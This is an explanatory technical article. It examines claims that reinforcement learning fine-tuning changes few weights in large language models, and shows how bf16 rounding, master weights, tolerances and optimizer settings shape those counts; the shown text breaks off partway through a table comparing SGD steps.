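# Parameter sparsity and functional simplicity in fine-tuning updates

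## Fine-tuning updates and the finding that reinforcement learning changes few weights

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable constants called weights. It takes in a text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Pretraining fits the weights to a huge body of text. Fine-tuning, a much shorter round of training, then adapts the model to a purpose such as following instructions or solving mathematics problems. Ordinary fine-tuning keeps the architecture and changes only the weights, so anyone who has the model from before and after can subtract one set of weights from the other to see what changed.

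Since 2025, several research groups have done this subtraction and found that reinforcement learning, one family of fine-tuning methods, often leaves most of a model's weights unchanged. This finding does not by itself imply that reinforcement learning changes a model only slightly or only in some simple way.

### Weights, updates and functions

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate given example outputs. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on outputs that it samples itself, and a reward scores each of them, for instance with 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, write both methods in one form. Training looks for the weights θ that maximise

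J(θ) = E[R(x, y)],

where x is a prompt, y is a response that comes from some distribution μ, R is the learning signal, and E is the average over prompts and responses. In SFT, μ is a fixed stock of demonstrations, and R is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the demonstration. In RL, μ is the model's own output distribution, which RL researchers call its policy, and R is the reward. An SFT demonstration can therefore be a text that the model would almost never have written. An RL response is something the model already produces.

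Write θ⁰ for the weights before fine-tuning and θ¹ for the weights after it. The update is the difference Δ = θ¹ − θ⁰, a list of n numbers, one for each weight. Update sparsity is the share of those numbers that are zero:

update sparsity = 1 − ||Δ||₀ / n,

where ||Δ||₀ counts the non-zero entries. In a model with 8 billion weights, an update sparsity of 80% still means that 1.6 billion weights changed. The measure also ignores how far a weight moved: a weight that shifts by a hair and one that doubles each add one to the count.

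A sparse update does not produce a sparse model, which is a model whose weights are mostly zero. The starting weights θ⁰ of an ordinary language model are almost all non-zero, and adding a mostly zero Δ leaves most of them unchanged, so the weights in θ¹ are almost all non-zero too.

Users of a model encounter only the function its weights compute, and the number of weights an update changes does not determine how much that function changes. For example, a toy network with two weights, a and b, might output a × b × x. With a = 2 and b = 3 it computes 6x, and it still computes 6x if both weights change to a = 6 and b = 1. Starting again from a = 2 and b = 3, changing only b to −3 reverses the sign of every non-zero output. Researchers distinguish weight space, which contains Δ and is where update sparsity is measured, from function space, the space of possible input-output behaviours.

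### How many weights changed

The best-known counts of changed weights come from Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*. For the headline result, they relied mostly on models that developers had published on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and compared the versions from before and after a training stage. They counted two weights as equal if the difference between them was at most 0.00001. All the models use bf16, a 16-bit number format that keeps few digits. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) points out that a fixed tolerance is poorly suited to that format.

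The RL side of the comparison is broader than the definition above. Besides methods that sample from the model during training (PPO, GRPO and PRIME), it includes DPO and its relatives ORPO, KTO and SimPO, which learn from a fixed set of answers marked as better or worse. The main table of Mukherjee and colleagues gives these figures:

| Method | Model after training | Samples from the model during training | Weights unchanged |
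|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Tulu 3 8B | no | 81.4% |
| DPO | Tulu 3 70B | no | 95.2% |
| GRPO | DeepSeekMath 7B | yes | 68.5% |
| GRPO | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | yes | 86.0% |
| ORPO | Mistral 7B | no | 76.9% |
| KTO | Eurus 7B | no | 96.0% |
| KTO | Llama 3 8B | no | 81.2% |
| PPO | Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | yes | 80.8% |
| SimPO | Llama 3 8B | no | 86.5% |
| PRIME | Eurus 2 7B | yes | 77.0% |

RL thus left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged. For the SFT stages of several of the same model families, Mukherjee and colleagues found only 6 to 15% unchanged. The two ranges probably use different tolerances. In the bar chart comparing SFT with RL, the RL bars run from about 68% to 88%, and several match the counts that the paper's appendix gives for a much stricter tolerance of 10⁻⁸. At that tolerance, the twelve RL models in the appendix kept 50.4% to 87.6% of their weights unchanged,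 still far more than the SFT stages. The contrast also holds in *The Path Not Taken*, which uses a count that adapts to the number format and reports 2.8% unchanged for an SFT stage, and 53.8% and 36.3% for two RL runs that started from the resulting model.

The "at least 68.5%" figure for unchanged weights applies to the ten rows of one table, not to RL in general. The appendix lists a second ORPO model at 53.2%, and in DPO runs that the researchers trained to compare random seeds, 63.3% of the weights did not change. The appendix also attributes the 86.5% for SimPO to a model related to the one named in the main table, and gives 76.4% for the named model. The overall pattern still holds despite these differences.

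### Where the changed weights lie

RL's changes are spread across the model's layers rather than concentrated in a few. Mukherjee and colleagues examined the DPO and PRIME models layer by layer and found that nearly every weight matrix has a similar share of changed entries. The exception is the layer normalization weights, a small set that rescales the signal between steps of the computation and hardly changes. Within each matrix, the changed entries are scattered widely enough that the update has nearly full rank, meaning that it acts in almost as many independent directions as the matrix allows.

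For PRIME the researchers also had a series of 21 checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training, and could follow weights over time. They report three groups:

- 72% of the weights never received an update.
- 8% moved during training, but their moves cancelled out by the end.
- 20% changed and stayed changed. These make up what the paper calls the subnetwork.

On average, only about 7% of the weights changed between one checkpoint and the next, so the 20% that had changed by the end accumulated over the run. Mukherjee and colleagues describe the remaining weights as untouched, but comparing saved checkpoints cannot quite establish this. The comparison misses changes too small to appear in the saved 16-bit values, and a weight can receive a gradient at every step without its stored value changing.

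If the subnetwork is a property of the pretrained model rather than of one training run, different runs should change the same weights. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this by measuring what share of the weights that changed in one run also changed in another. They compared this share with the overlap expected by chance, which is 36.7% if the second run changed 36.7% of all weights. The share can depend on which run is taken first, because the two sets of changed weights can differ in size.

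| What differed between the two runs | Overlap, first run's set | By chance | Overlap, second run's set | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 60.5% | 36.7% | 60.6% | 36.7% |
| Training data | 26.7% | 14.6% | 67.1% | 36.7% |
| Seed, data and algorithm (DPO against PRIME) | 59.1% | 23.0% | 33.2% | 12.9% |

The overlaps are 1.6 to 2.6 times those expected by chance. The researchers conclude that the pretrained model contains a partly transferable structure and suggest practical uses, such as finding the subnetwork with a method that needs less compute, like DPO, and reusing part of it in one that needs more, like PPO.

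The overlap is real, but uniform chance is an easy baseline to beat because it assumes that every weight is equally likely to register a change. If that likelihood depends on something unrelated to the task, such as a weight's size, two unrelated runs will overlap by more than chance. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied on-policy distillation, a related method in which a stronger teacher model grades each token of the model's own responses, and found that the visible changes fell disproportionately on weights that were small to begin with. If RL also changes small weights disproportionately, two runs would share many changed weights without having learned anything in common. A fairer baseline would draw its random sets from weights of matching size.

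Even two runs that differed only in their random seed disagreed on about four in ten of the weights they changed.

### Retraining only the changed weights

Counting the weights that changed does not show whether the others could have mattered, so Mukherjee and colleagues trained each model twice. They first fine-tuned it in the ordinary way and recorded a mask, a list with 1 for each weight that had changed by the end and 0 for each that had not. Then they went back to the starting model and trained again with the same data, settings and number of steps, but multiplied the gradient by the mask before every step so that weights outside the mask could not change. They did this with DPO on a Tulu 3 model with 8 billion weights, and with PRIME on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion.

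The restricted models did as well on tests as the fully trained ones. The masked DPO model averaged 41.9% over five sets of reasoning and knowledge questions, against 40.3% for full training. The masked PRIME model solved 72.2% of MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style mathematics problems, against 69.8%. The researchers suggest that freezing the other weights may even help. But with 500 problems, sampling error is about two percentage points on each score, so it is safer to conclude that the two kinds of training did equally well.

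Mukherjee and colleagues also make a stronger conjecture, that masked training produces nearly the same weights as full training. Within a tolerance of 10⁻⁵, 94.0% of the final weights matched between the two runs in DPO and 90.5% in PRIME. Within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, 100% matched in both.

The 94.0% and 90.5% agreement figures include weights outside the mask, which match by construction because full training left them at their starting values and masked training was not allowed to move them. If the DPO run was about as sparse as the published Tulu model, the starting model would already agree with the fully trained one on about 81% of weights. For PRIME, the corresponding figure is about 77%. By this arithmetic, masked training reproduced the final value of roughly two thirds of the weights that DPO had changed and nearly six in ten of those that PRIME had changed. This is substantial agreement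 between two runs, but considerably less than the overall percentages suggest.

The 100% figure is harder to interpret, because a tolerance wide enough to hide the difference between two trained models may also hide the changes made by training. Comparing the starting model with the fully trained one at the same 10⁻⁴ tolerance would show how much of the update remains. The appendix table comes close to this comparison, giving update sparsity for twelve models at four tolerances, but the widest is 10⁻⁵. Even at that tolerance, some updates have largely vanished. For the KTO version of Eurus 7B, the share of weights counted as changed falls from 28.2% at 10⁻⁸ to 4.0% at 10⁻⁵. The drop is smaller for the published DPO model, from 24.0% to 18.6%, and for the PRIME model, from 24.7% to 23.0%.

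Both retraining experiments used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. With the Adam family of optimizers, the usual choice for language models, a single step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at most, so a weight would need about 200 full-size steps in the same direction to move 10⁻⁴. Many of the weights that changed will have moved less than that, and for them the wider tolerance hides the update itself as well as any difference between the two runs. Rounding prevents a firm conclusion, because in bf16 the neighbouring values of a weight larger than about 0.016 are more than 10⁻⁴ apart, and any visible change to such a weight would exceed the tolerance. The starting model might therefore match the trained one on 99% of weights, on 100%, or on some lower share. Without that figure, the 100% match between the two runs is weak evidence that they ended in the same place.

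Later work also examined the claim that these particular weights are the ones that matter. Yu and colleagues repeated the masked-training experiment for on-policy distillation and again nearly recovered the performance of full training. But *Random Sparse Subnetworks Suffice for RLVR* added a control that the original experiment lacked, training only a randomly chosen 1% of the weights. (RLVR is RL with verifiable rewards, such as a checked final answer.) Across three models and two kinds of task, this matched or exceeded the performance of full training. Different random masks shared almost no weights. The number of weights in both of two masks, divided by the number in at least one, was at most 0.005, which is about what independent draws of 1% would give.

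In an earlier, smaller version of that experiment, Adewuyi (2025, *Beyond the Lottery Ticket*) trained a model of half a billion weights to sort names alphabetically. His random masks worked only after he raised the learning rate to between 50 and 100 times that of full training. This may partly explain why Zhang and colleagues found random masks clearly worse than masks that selected the weights to which the model's outputs were most sensitive. Those selected masks recovered 85% of the gain from full training with 0.1% of the weights and 99% with 5%.

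The two results are compatible if very many sets of weights are enough for the task but some are easier to train than others. Zhang and colleagues note that the sparse subset that supports learning need not be unique. The retraining experiment therefore shows that the changed weights were enough for the task, but not that the task needed them or that the skill is located in them.

### The explanation from near-policy data

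Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity of RL updates more to the training data than to the reward or the algorithm. They reason that a model's weights need little adjustment when it learns from responses to which it already gives a high probability. On this account, sparsity depends mainly on whether the data lie near the policy, that is, close to what the model would have written without further training.

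The evidence comes from SFT on a model's own outputs and DPO on answers unlike the model's own. In rejection sampling, a form of SFT, the model writes many answers and then imitates the correct ones. This left 91.2% of the weights in Qwen2.5-Math-7B unchanged, and a repeated version left 69.4% unchanged, so both updates were as sparse as those from RL. The two DPO models had only 6.8% and 7.7% of their weights unchanged, which made their updates as dense as those from ordinary SFT.

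Penalizing drift from the starting model and clipping large gradients are both common in RL, but neither explains the small updates well. A GRPO run left 69.8% of weights unchanged with the drift penalty and 68.8% without it. Prior SFT is not necessary either, since DeepSeek-R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to RL and left 86.0% of its weights unchanged.

On-policy distillation also fits the explanation. Yu and colleagues found that it produces small, sparse updates even though the teacher gives feedback on every token, whereas RL often gives the model one number for a whole response. This suggests that the sparsity depends on where the responses come from rather than on the amount of feedback.

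Zhang and colleagues have put the intuition into a formula. For each weight i they bound the expected gradient g_i:

|g_i| ≤ (scale of the learning signal) × √F_i.

F_i measures how much the probabilities of the model's own responses change when that weight changes slightly. If they barely change, the expected gradient is small, whatever the reward. The bound covers SFT as well as RL, but in SFT the first factor grows when the demonstrations differ greatly from what the model would write, and then a small F_i no longer guarantees a small gradient. The result applies to a single step, and how steps add up to a final update depends on the rest of the training procedure.

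That dependence is the main weakness of the near-policy explanation as Mukherjee and colleagues first tested it. Most of their comparisons use models that other people had trained, and they could not always find out the training settings. The SFT and RL runs may therefore differ in learning rate, length and other settings as well as in the source of the data, and they acknowledge that fully controlled experiments were too expensive. The choice of optimizer, at least, has a large effect. In *Do We Need Adam?* (2026), RL on the same 8-billion-weight model left about 90% of the weights unchanged with one common optimizer and 99.99% with another. Near-policy data may well be a cause of sparse updates, but it cannot be the only factor that determines how many weights change.

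### From few weights to simple learning

Mukherjee and colleagues connect their counts to a result about forgetting. Other researchers had found that RL preserves a model's earlier abilities better than SFT does, and the paper offers the smaller number of changed weights as a possible reason. The researchers word this cautiously, with "potentially" and "possibly", and they do not claim that RL teaches simple things. But their suggestion is the first step of a longer chain that is easy to slide along:

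1. Fine-tuning changed few weights.
2. So the model's behaviour moved little.
3. So the change in behaviour is simple.
4. So what the model learned is simple.

Each "so" needs its own support. The step from 1 to 2 treats the number of weights changed as a measure of how much the model's function changed. The toy network already showed that changing one weight can reverse every output, and there are less artificial examples in full-size models. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Reasoning and Adaptation* describes a method that only learns which weights to set to zero. On the largest models in the study, deleting fewer than 0.05% of the weights matched the accuracy of full fine-tuning for RL, SFT and a form of distillation. Updates with a sparsity above 99.95% therefore improved accuracy as much as full training did. A deleted weight may move much further than a weight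 updated by RL, but counting changed weights does not measure how far each one moved.

The step from 2 to 3 conflates small changes with simple ones. A change to a language model is small if the model's outputs on some set of prompts stay nearly the same. It is simple if a short description, given the original model, is enough to say how the outputs differ. Measuring one property does not establish the other. For example, correcting forty unrelated misprints in a long novel is a small change, but no description of it is much shorter than the list of corrections. Switching a country from driving on the left to driving on the right can be described completely in one sentence, but it alters what every driver does on every journey.

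The last step depends on the words "given the original model". Suppose fine-tuning leads a model that already knows French to answer every question in French. The change is simple, and in one sense so is what the model learned, which is a rule about which language to use. But the behaviour a user now sees is fluent French, which is complex and came from pretraining. The RL results in mathematics are ambiguous in the same way. If RL mostly leads a model to use methods it already had, the change could have a short description even though the model's reasoning is still intricate. If RL builds new methods, the description would have to include them. An update sparsity of 80% is compatible with both possibilities.

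## How bf16 rounding hides small updates

Most update sparsity figures come from comparing two files of 16-bit weights. A weight counts as changed only if training moved it far enough to alter its 16-bit value, and one RL step is far too small to do that for most weights in a language model. The count therefore depends on the number format's rounding as well as on training.

### The gaps between bf16 numbers

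The bf16 format (short for bfloat16) works like scientific notation in binary. One bit gives the sign, eight bits give a power of two, and seven bits give a fraction:

w = ± 1.f₁f₂…f₇ × 2^e

Seven bits have 2⁷ = 128 combinations, so bf16 has 128 evenly spaced numbers from each power of two up to the next. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring numbers are 1/128 apart, or about 0.0078. Between 8 and 16 they are 0.0625 apart, and between 1/64 and 1/32, a range that contains many of a language model's weights, they are about 0.00012 apart. In general, the spacing at a weight w is

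spacing(w) = 2^(⌊log₂|w|⌋ − 7),

where the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down to a whole number. The spacing is always between 1/256 and 1/128 of the weight's own size. The ordinary 32-bit format, fp32, covers the same range of sizes but has 23 fraction bits, which makes its spacing 65,536 times finer.

When a computation gives a value between two bf16 numbers, software normally rounds it to the nearer one. A weight that starts on a bf16 number therefore keeps its bf16 value until it has moved more than half the spacing between adjacent bf16 numbers. Half the spacing is 2^(⌊log₂|w|⌋ − 8), which lies between |w|/512 and |w|/256. Researchers often quote |w|/256 as the threshold, but this can be up to twice the true value.

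For example, suppose two weights are trained with Adam at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which is common in RL. Each step then moves both weights by about 10⁻⁶.

| | Weight near 0.02 | Weight near 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| log₂ of the weight, rounded down | −6 | −14 |
| Spacing | 2⁻¹³ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2⁻²¹ ≈ 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Half the spacing | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Steps in one direction before the bf16 value changes | about 61 | 1 |

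Hugging Face's *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (2026) uses the |w|/256 shortcut to estimate the number of steps. The shortcut would give about 78 steps for the larger weight.

Both weights move by the same amount at each step, but that amount is 1% of the smaller weight and 0.005% of the larger one. Adam moves most weights by similar amounts, so a count of changed bf16 values is biased towards small weights. This bias may explain part of the overlap between the changed weights of different runs.

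Few weights are small enough to change in a single step. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that the median weight magnitude in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters ranged from about 0.010 to 0.018. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, a typical step is likely to change a weight's bf16 value only if the weight's magnitude is below about 0.0008, and 94.8% to 97.6% of the weights were larger.

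Adam can sometimes take a step larger than the learning rate η. Miahi and Belilovsky prove that, without weight decay, a step late in training is at most

η × √((1 − β₁)/(1 − β₂)),

where β₁ and β₂ set how slowly Adam's running averages of the gradient and of its square forget old values. With the default settings of 0.9 and 0.999 the limit is ten times the learning rate. With β₂ = 0.95, which many developers of language models use, it is about 1.4 times. The larger limit needs an unusual history, in which a long run of tiny gradients gives way to large ones, so steps close to the learning rate are the more realistic case. From the sizes of the weights alone, Miahi and Belilovsky predict that 95% to 98% of bf16 values will be the same after a step as before it.

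### Two copies of the weights

If training software kept only bf16 weights, steps too small to change a value would be lost instead of adding up. Standard training software avoids this by keeping master weights, a 32-bit copy that the optimizer updates, and rounding them to bf16 to compute the model's outputs. In RL, a separate program usually generates the responses from a bf16 copy, called the served copy. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, examined six open-source RL frameworks and found that all of them make this copy by rounding to the nearest value.

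Master weights let small steps add up. In the example above, the weight near 0.02 keeps the same bf16 value for about 61 steps while its master weight changes. When the master weight passes the midpoint between two bf16 numbers, the bf16 value jumps by a whole spacing. A visible change is one large enough to alter the bf16 value. If the steps keep reversing direction, the master weight may move back and forth indefinitely without a visible change. But even a tiny step can carry a master weight past a midpoint if it is already close, so half the spacing is an exact threshold only for a weight that starts on a bf16 number. All weights start on one if the model was released in bf16.

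Hugging Face's experiments show how master weights can affect training. In a deliberately trivial task, a model with 0.6 billion weights earned more reward for shorter responses. With 32-bit master weights and bf16 computation, the model learned the task at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. With bf16 weights and no master copy, it failed at that rate but succeeded at 10⁻⁵, where each step is ten times larger.

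Lost updates can also make ordinary fine-tuning look sparse. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026), a study of models that control robots, cites work on small language models in which full fine-tuning left 77% to 98% of bf16 weights unchanged. That is close to the range in the best-known RL results. A high share of unchanged weights is therefore weak evidence about the training method unless we also know the number format and how master weights were handled.

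### A tolerance that fits the format

The fixed tolerance of 10⁻⁵ that Mukherjee and colleagues used misses some visible changes. Bf16 numbers below about 0.002 are at most 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ apart, so a weight of that size can move to the next bf16 value and still be counted as unchanged. Above 0.002 the spacing is at least 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, so every visible change exceeds the tolerance. When both files are in bf16, the tolerance can therefore only undercount changes, and the changes it misses are in the small weights that are most likely to change visibly.

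*The Path Not Taken* gives the extreme case of a weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002. The weight moves through 128 successive bf16 values, yet the fixed tolerance counts it as unchanged. Undercounting can be substantial in practice. In the KTO version of Eurus 7B, about 24% of the weights counted as changed at a tolerance of 10⁻⁸ but not at 10⁻⁵. If both files hold bf16 values, those weights must all be smaller than 0.002 in magnitude.

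*The Path Not Taken* points out that a fixed tolerance can also overcount. The numbers 1024.001 and 1024.002 differ by more than 10⁻⁵, but both round to 1024 in bf16. This error arises only when researchers compare weights in a finer format than bf16, and weights anywhere near that size are rare in language models.

The paper replaces the fixed tolerance with a relative one. It counts a weight w and its later value ŵ as unchanged if

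|ŵ − w| ≤ 0.001 × max(|w|, |ŵ|).

Two different bf16 numbers of ordinary size always differ by at least 1/256, or about 0.39%, of the larger one. A tolerance of 0.1% is too small to hide even the smallest visible change, so the test gives the same answer as checking whether all 16 bits match. With this test, the SFT stages in the study left between 0.6% and 18.8% of weights unchanged, and the RL stages left between 36.3% and 91.7%. The following rows show some of the spread:

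| Model after training | Starting model | Method | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | Qwen3-8B-Base | SFT | 0.6% |
| Klear-Reasoner-8B | Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | RL | 69.5% |
| UniReason-Qwen3-14B-think-SFT | Qwen3-14B-Base | SFT | 18.8% |
| UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL | Qwen3-14B-Base | RL | 68.3% |
| DeepCoder-1.5B-Preview | DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | RL | 45.5% |
| UloRL-A3B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | RL | 91.7% |

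Several of the RL figures are lower than those of Mukherjee and colleagues, but the two studies examined different models, so the tolerance may explain only part of the gap. The relative test also misses changes in the master weights that were too small to alter their rounded bf16 values.

### Changes per step and changes over a whole run

To find out how much of this hidden movement there is, Miahi and Belilovsky trained their five models with GRPO, a common RL algorithm, on competition-style mathematics problems. They ran 400 steps at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ with four random seeds, and compared the bf16 values bit by bit before and after each step.

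About 99% of the weights received a non-zero gradient at each step, but about 99% of the bf16 values stayed the same. The unchanged share was above 98% even at the steps with the most changes, and also when measured over eight steps. Miahi and Belilovsky used this in PULSE, a method that sends only the changed bf16 values from the training machines to the machines that generate responses. For a model with 7 billion weights, PULSE cut the average transfer from 14 gigabytes to 108 megabytes, and the receiving machines could still reconstruct the bf16 weights exactly.

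These measurements are evidence against the claim that RL never changes most weights. However, they come from different runs, so they do not directly correct the 72% that Mukherjee and colleagues reported for PRIME.

A per-step count also measures something different from a start-to-end count. If 1% of bf16 values change at each step, 400 steps produce an average of four changes per weight. If each step changed different weights, every weight would have changed after 100 steps. Start-to-end counts are usually much lower than 100%, which suggests that visible changes repeatedly affect the same weights or cancel one another.

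In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this repetition in a model with 30 billion weights. For each weight matrix, they calculated what share of the values that changed at one step had also changed at an earlier step. By the tenth step, the share was between about 72% and 77% for most matrices. Only about 0.6% of values changed at each step, so the share would have been about 6% at most if those values had been chosen independently at random. The spacing formula would lead us to expect this pattern, because small weights can change visibly at almost every step, but Hu and colleagues did not test whether weight size explains it.

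They also counted changes in the master weights and in the bf16 copy at the same steps. Across five RL settings, 99.4% to 99.7% of the 32-bit values changed per step, against 0.6% to 0.7% of the bf16 values. In the GRPO setting they extended the comparison to two more formats:

| Number format | Fraction bits | Values changed per step |
|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 23 | 99.46% |
| fp16 | 10 | 2.43% |
| bf16 | 7 | 0.61% |
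| FP8 | 2 or 3 | 0.07% |

The optimizer updates were the same in every row, so the choice of format alone reduced the number of changed weights from nearly all of them to fewer than one in a thousand.

A similar gap can appear when weights are compared before and after training. Gao and Gao cite a study of distillation from several teacher models in which 97% of the 32-bit master weights changed but only 7% to 11% of their bf16 values did.

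The 32-bit count of changed weights is hardly more informative about behaviour than the bf16 count, so a high count doesn't show that RL changes a model thoroughly. Near 0.02, neighbouring fp32 numbers are only about 2 × 10⁻⁹ apart, so a step of 10⁻⁶ crosses more than 500 of them. Almost any weight with a non-zero gradient will therefore count as changed, however little it matters to the output.

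### The same training in 32 bits

If rounding produces the sparsity, training entirely in 32 bits should remove it. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, ran this control while testing whether sparse updates could explain why RL forgets less than SFT. Their RL updates were sparse in bf16. When they repeated the training in fp32, the models performed identically to the bf16 ones, but the updates had no sparsity.

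This is strong evidence against the idea that RL works by leaving most of the weights alone, since training that moved all of them did equally well. However, Shenfeld and colleagues describe the result in a few sentences and give no counts or scores for the two versions. They report identical performance, but two models with equal scores can still answer individual questions differently. *The Path Not Taken* accepts that rounding hides small changes but argues that precision is not the whole cause of the sparsity.

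### One optimizer step in two formats

The 32-bit control compares models at the end of training. Gao and Gao compared them after a single step with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, using 64 knights-and-knaves puzzles. In these puzzles, the solver must work out from islanders' statements which of them always tell the truth and which always lie.

A 32-bit copy of the model solved 17% of the puzzles before the step and 84% after it. The bf16 copy, made by rounding to the nearest value, stayed at 19% over three steps. With 64 puzzles, sampling error is about five percentage points on each score, so chance cannot plausibly explain the gap.

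In separate measurements on a model with 1.7 billion weights, Gao and Gao found that only 0.4% to 0.5% of the bf16 values changed per step. Measured in bf16, such a step would therefore look like a very sparse update. Yet the same step, kept in 32 bits, greatly changed the model's score on these puzzles. Most of that effect must have come from changes too small for bf16 to record.

Such small changes can matter because there are so many of them and they are coordinated. To a first approximation, a step changes the training objective J by

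ΔJ ≈ Σ gᵢ Δᵢ,

where gᵢ is the gradient for weight i, Δᵢ is the change to that weight, and the sum runs over all the weights. On its first step, Adam moves every weight by the learning rate η in whichever direction improves the objective. Every term in the sum is then positive, and the total is η × Σ|gᵢ|. With 1.7 billion weights and η = 10⁻⁶, that comes to 1,700 times the average size of a gradient. Rounding to bf16 removes nearly all of the terms.

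The experiment shows that changing each weight by far less than one bf16 spacing can alter behaviour a great deal when the changes are spread across the whole model. It does not show that a published bf16 model contains hidden changes. The served copy behaved as before, and a file of bf16 weights holds only its bf16 values. A count of the weights that changed in bf16 can describe such a file correctly and still misrepresent what the optimizer did.

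There are reasons to be cautious about the size of the jump. Gao and Gao also ran full training on knights-and-knaves puzzles with a rounding method that lets small updates through, and accuracy rose from an initial 12% to 51% at step 9 and 79% at step 19. That is fast, but much slower than a jump to 84% in one step. The puzzles also require the final answer in a particular format, so a model that already reasoned well could gain many points by learning the format. We cannot tell this apart from better reasoning by accuracy alone.

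The work is an October 2026 preprint. Gao and Gao tested models with at most 4 billion weights, used the same training implementation for all experiments, and ran several configurations with only one random seed.

### Master and served weights that behave differently

The served copy lags behind the master weights because it changes only when a master weight crosses a midpoint. Gao and Gao estimate the delay at 50 to 150 steps. During this time, the reward is based on the served copy's responses and the gradient is computed from the bf16 values, but the optimizer applies each update to the master weights. Some of the changes that accumulate in the master weights therefore never affect a rewarded response.

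As a result, the master weights can score lower than the served copy. After 99 steps of a run on programming problems, the served copy solved 59.8% of HumanEval+, a set of 164 test problems, while the master weights solved 9.1%, the largest gap Gao and Gao found. In five of the nine ordinary runs where they tested both copies, the scores differed by at least 12 points at some checkpoint, and in two runs the gap was still that large at the end. The gap could also close within 50 steps.

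No bf16 values would differ between these two models, because rounding the master weights gives exactly the served copy. No weight differs by more than about 0.4% of its size, yet the two models differ by 50 points on the test. Models whose weights match in bf16 can therefore still behave differently when one of them exists in a finer format.

The same problem can occur when a developer saves the master weights and later converts them to another format. Gao and Gao converted one set of saved master weights in several ways. The bf16 version solved 58.5% of HumanEval+ problems, with responses averaging 344 tokens. The fp16 version, which has three more fraction bits and so keeps more of the untested changes to the weights, solved 16.5%, with responses averaging 1,679 tokens.

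To remove the lag, Gao and Gao replaced rounding to nearest with stochastic rounding, which chooses between the two neighbouring bf16 values at random, with the nearer value more likely. A master weight a quarter of the way from one value to the next rounds up a quarter of the time, so the bf16 copy matches the master on average. They also computed the training gradient on the same copy that generated the responses. With both changes, the scores of the master and served weights stayed within 3 points of each other at every checkpoint in 12 runs.

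The new rounding rule also raised the share of served weights that changed per step from about 0.5% to 2–15%. Some of those changes are random flips between neighbouring values, so the higher share does not mean the model learned proportionally more.

Of 25 matched pairs of runs, the new method scored more than one point higher than rounding to nearest in 18, within one point of it in six, and lower in one. The gains were largest on tasks with long responses. On some other tasks the two methods scored almost the same, such as 99.2% and 98.8% on knights-and-knaves with a model of 4 billion weights. This helps reconcile the preprint with the 32-bit control of Shenfeld and colleagues, since hidden updates may slow or destabilise learning on some tasks and make no difference to the final score on others.

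No independent group appears to have repeated the one-step experiment, but there is related evidence. *Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (2026) reports that, at learning rates around 10⁻⁶, RL in bf16 needs more steps than RL in fp16 to reach the same reward. It attributes the delay to bf16 weights that stay fixed for several steps while their 32-bit master copies change, and finds that stochastic rounding lets bf16 converge as quickly as fp16. This supports the claim that rounding keeps useful updates out of the bf16 copy, but it does not test whether a single step can raise a model's accuracy from 17% to 84%.

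## How the optimizer, learning rate and training length set the count

A weight's bf16 value changes only if the weight moves far enough to round to a different number. The distance it moves depends on the optimizer, the learning rate and the number of training steps. Developers choose these settings for speed, stability and memory use, but each can greatly change update sparsity without a matching change in test scores.

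### The SGD and Adam update rules

The simplest optimizer, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), moves each weight w by its gradient g times the learning rate η:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η gₜ

The minus sign appears because g is the gradient of a loss, which training reduces. In RL, the loss is the negative of the objective J. Under SGD, a gradient a thousand times larger produces a step a thousand times larger.

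Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second:

mₜ = β₁ mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁) gₜ

vₜ = β₂ vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂) gₜ²

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε)

The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero, and ε is a tiny constant, often 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero. AdamW, the variant most language model developers use, also shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

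Dividing m̂ by √v̂ cancels the gradient's size, so if every gradient were a thousand times larger, both would grow a thousandfold and the step would stay the same. With a constant gradient, the ratio m̂/√v̂ is 1 or −1, and each step moves the weight by the learning rate. When the gradient varies, the ratio is usually smaller in magnitude. Even if the gradient is pure noise with an average of zero, a running average with β₁ = 0.9 does not cancel it completely, and the ratio's magnitude is typically about 0.23.

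Ratios far above 1 are rare. Miahi and Belilovsky built an artificial gradient history to produce high ratios, and even there the ratio peaked at 6.6. Gao and Gao measured the ratio in real training and used it to calculate that 0.3% to 0.7% of bf16 values should change per step at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which agrees with their direct count.

Suppose two weights are both near 0.02, so each must move about 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ before its bf16 value changes. Weight A has a steady gradient of 10⁻⁴, and weight B has a steady gradient of 10⁻⁷.

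| | Weight A | Weight B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁷ |
| SGD step at η = 0.1 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁸ |
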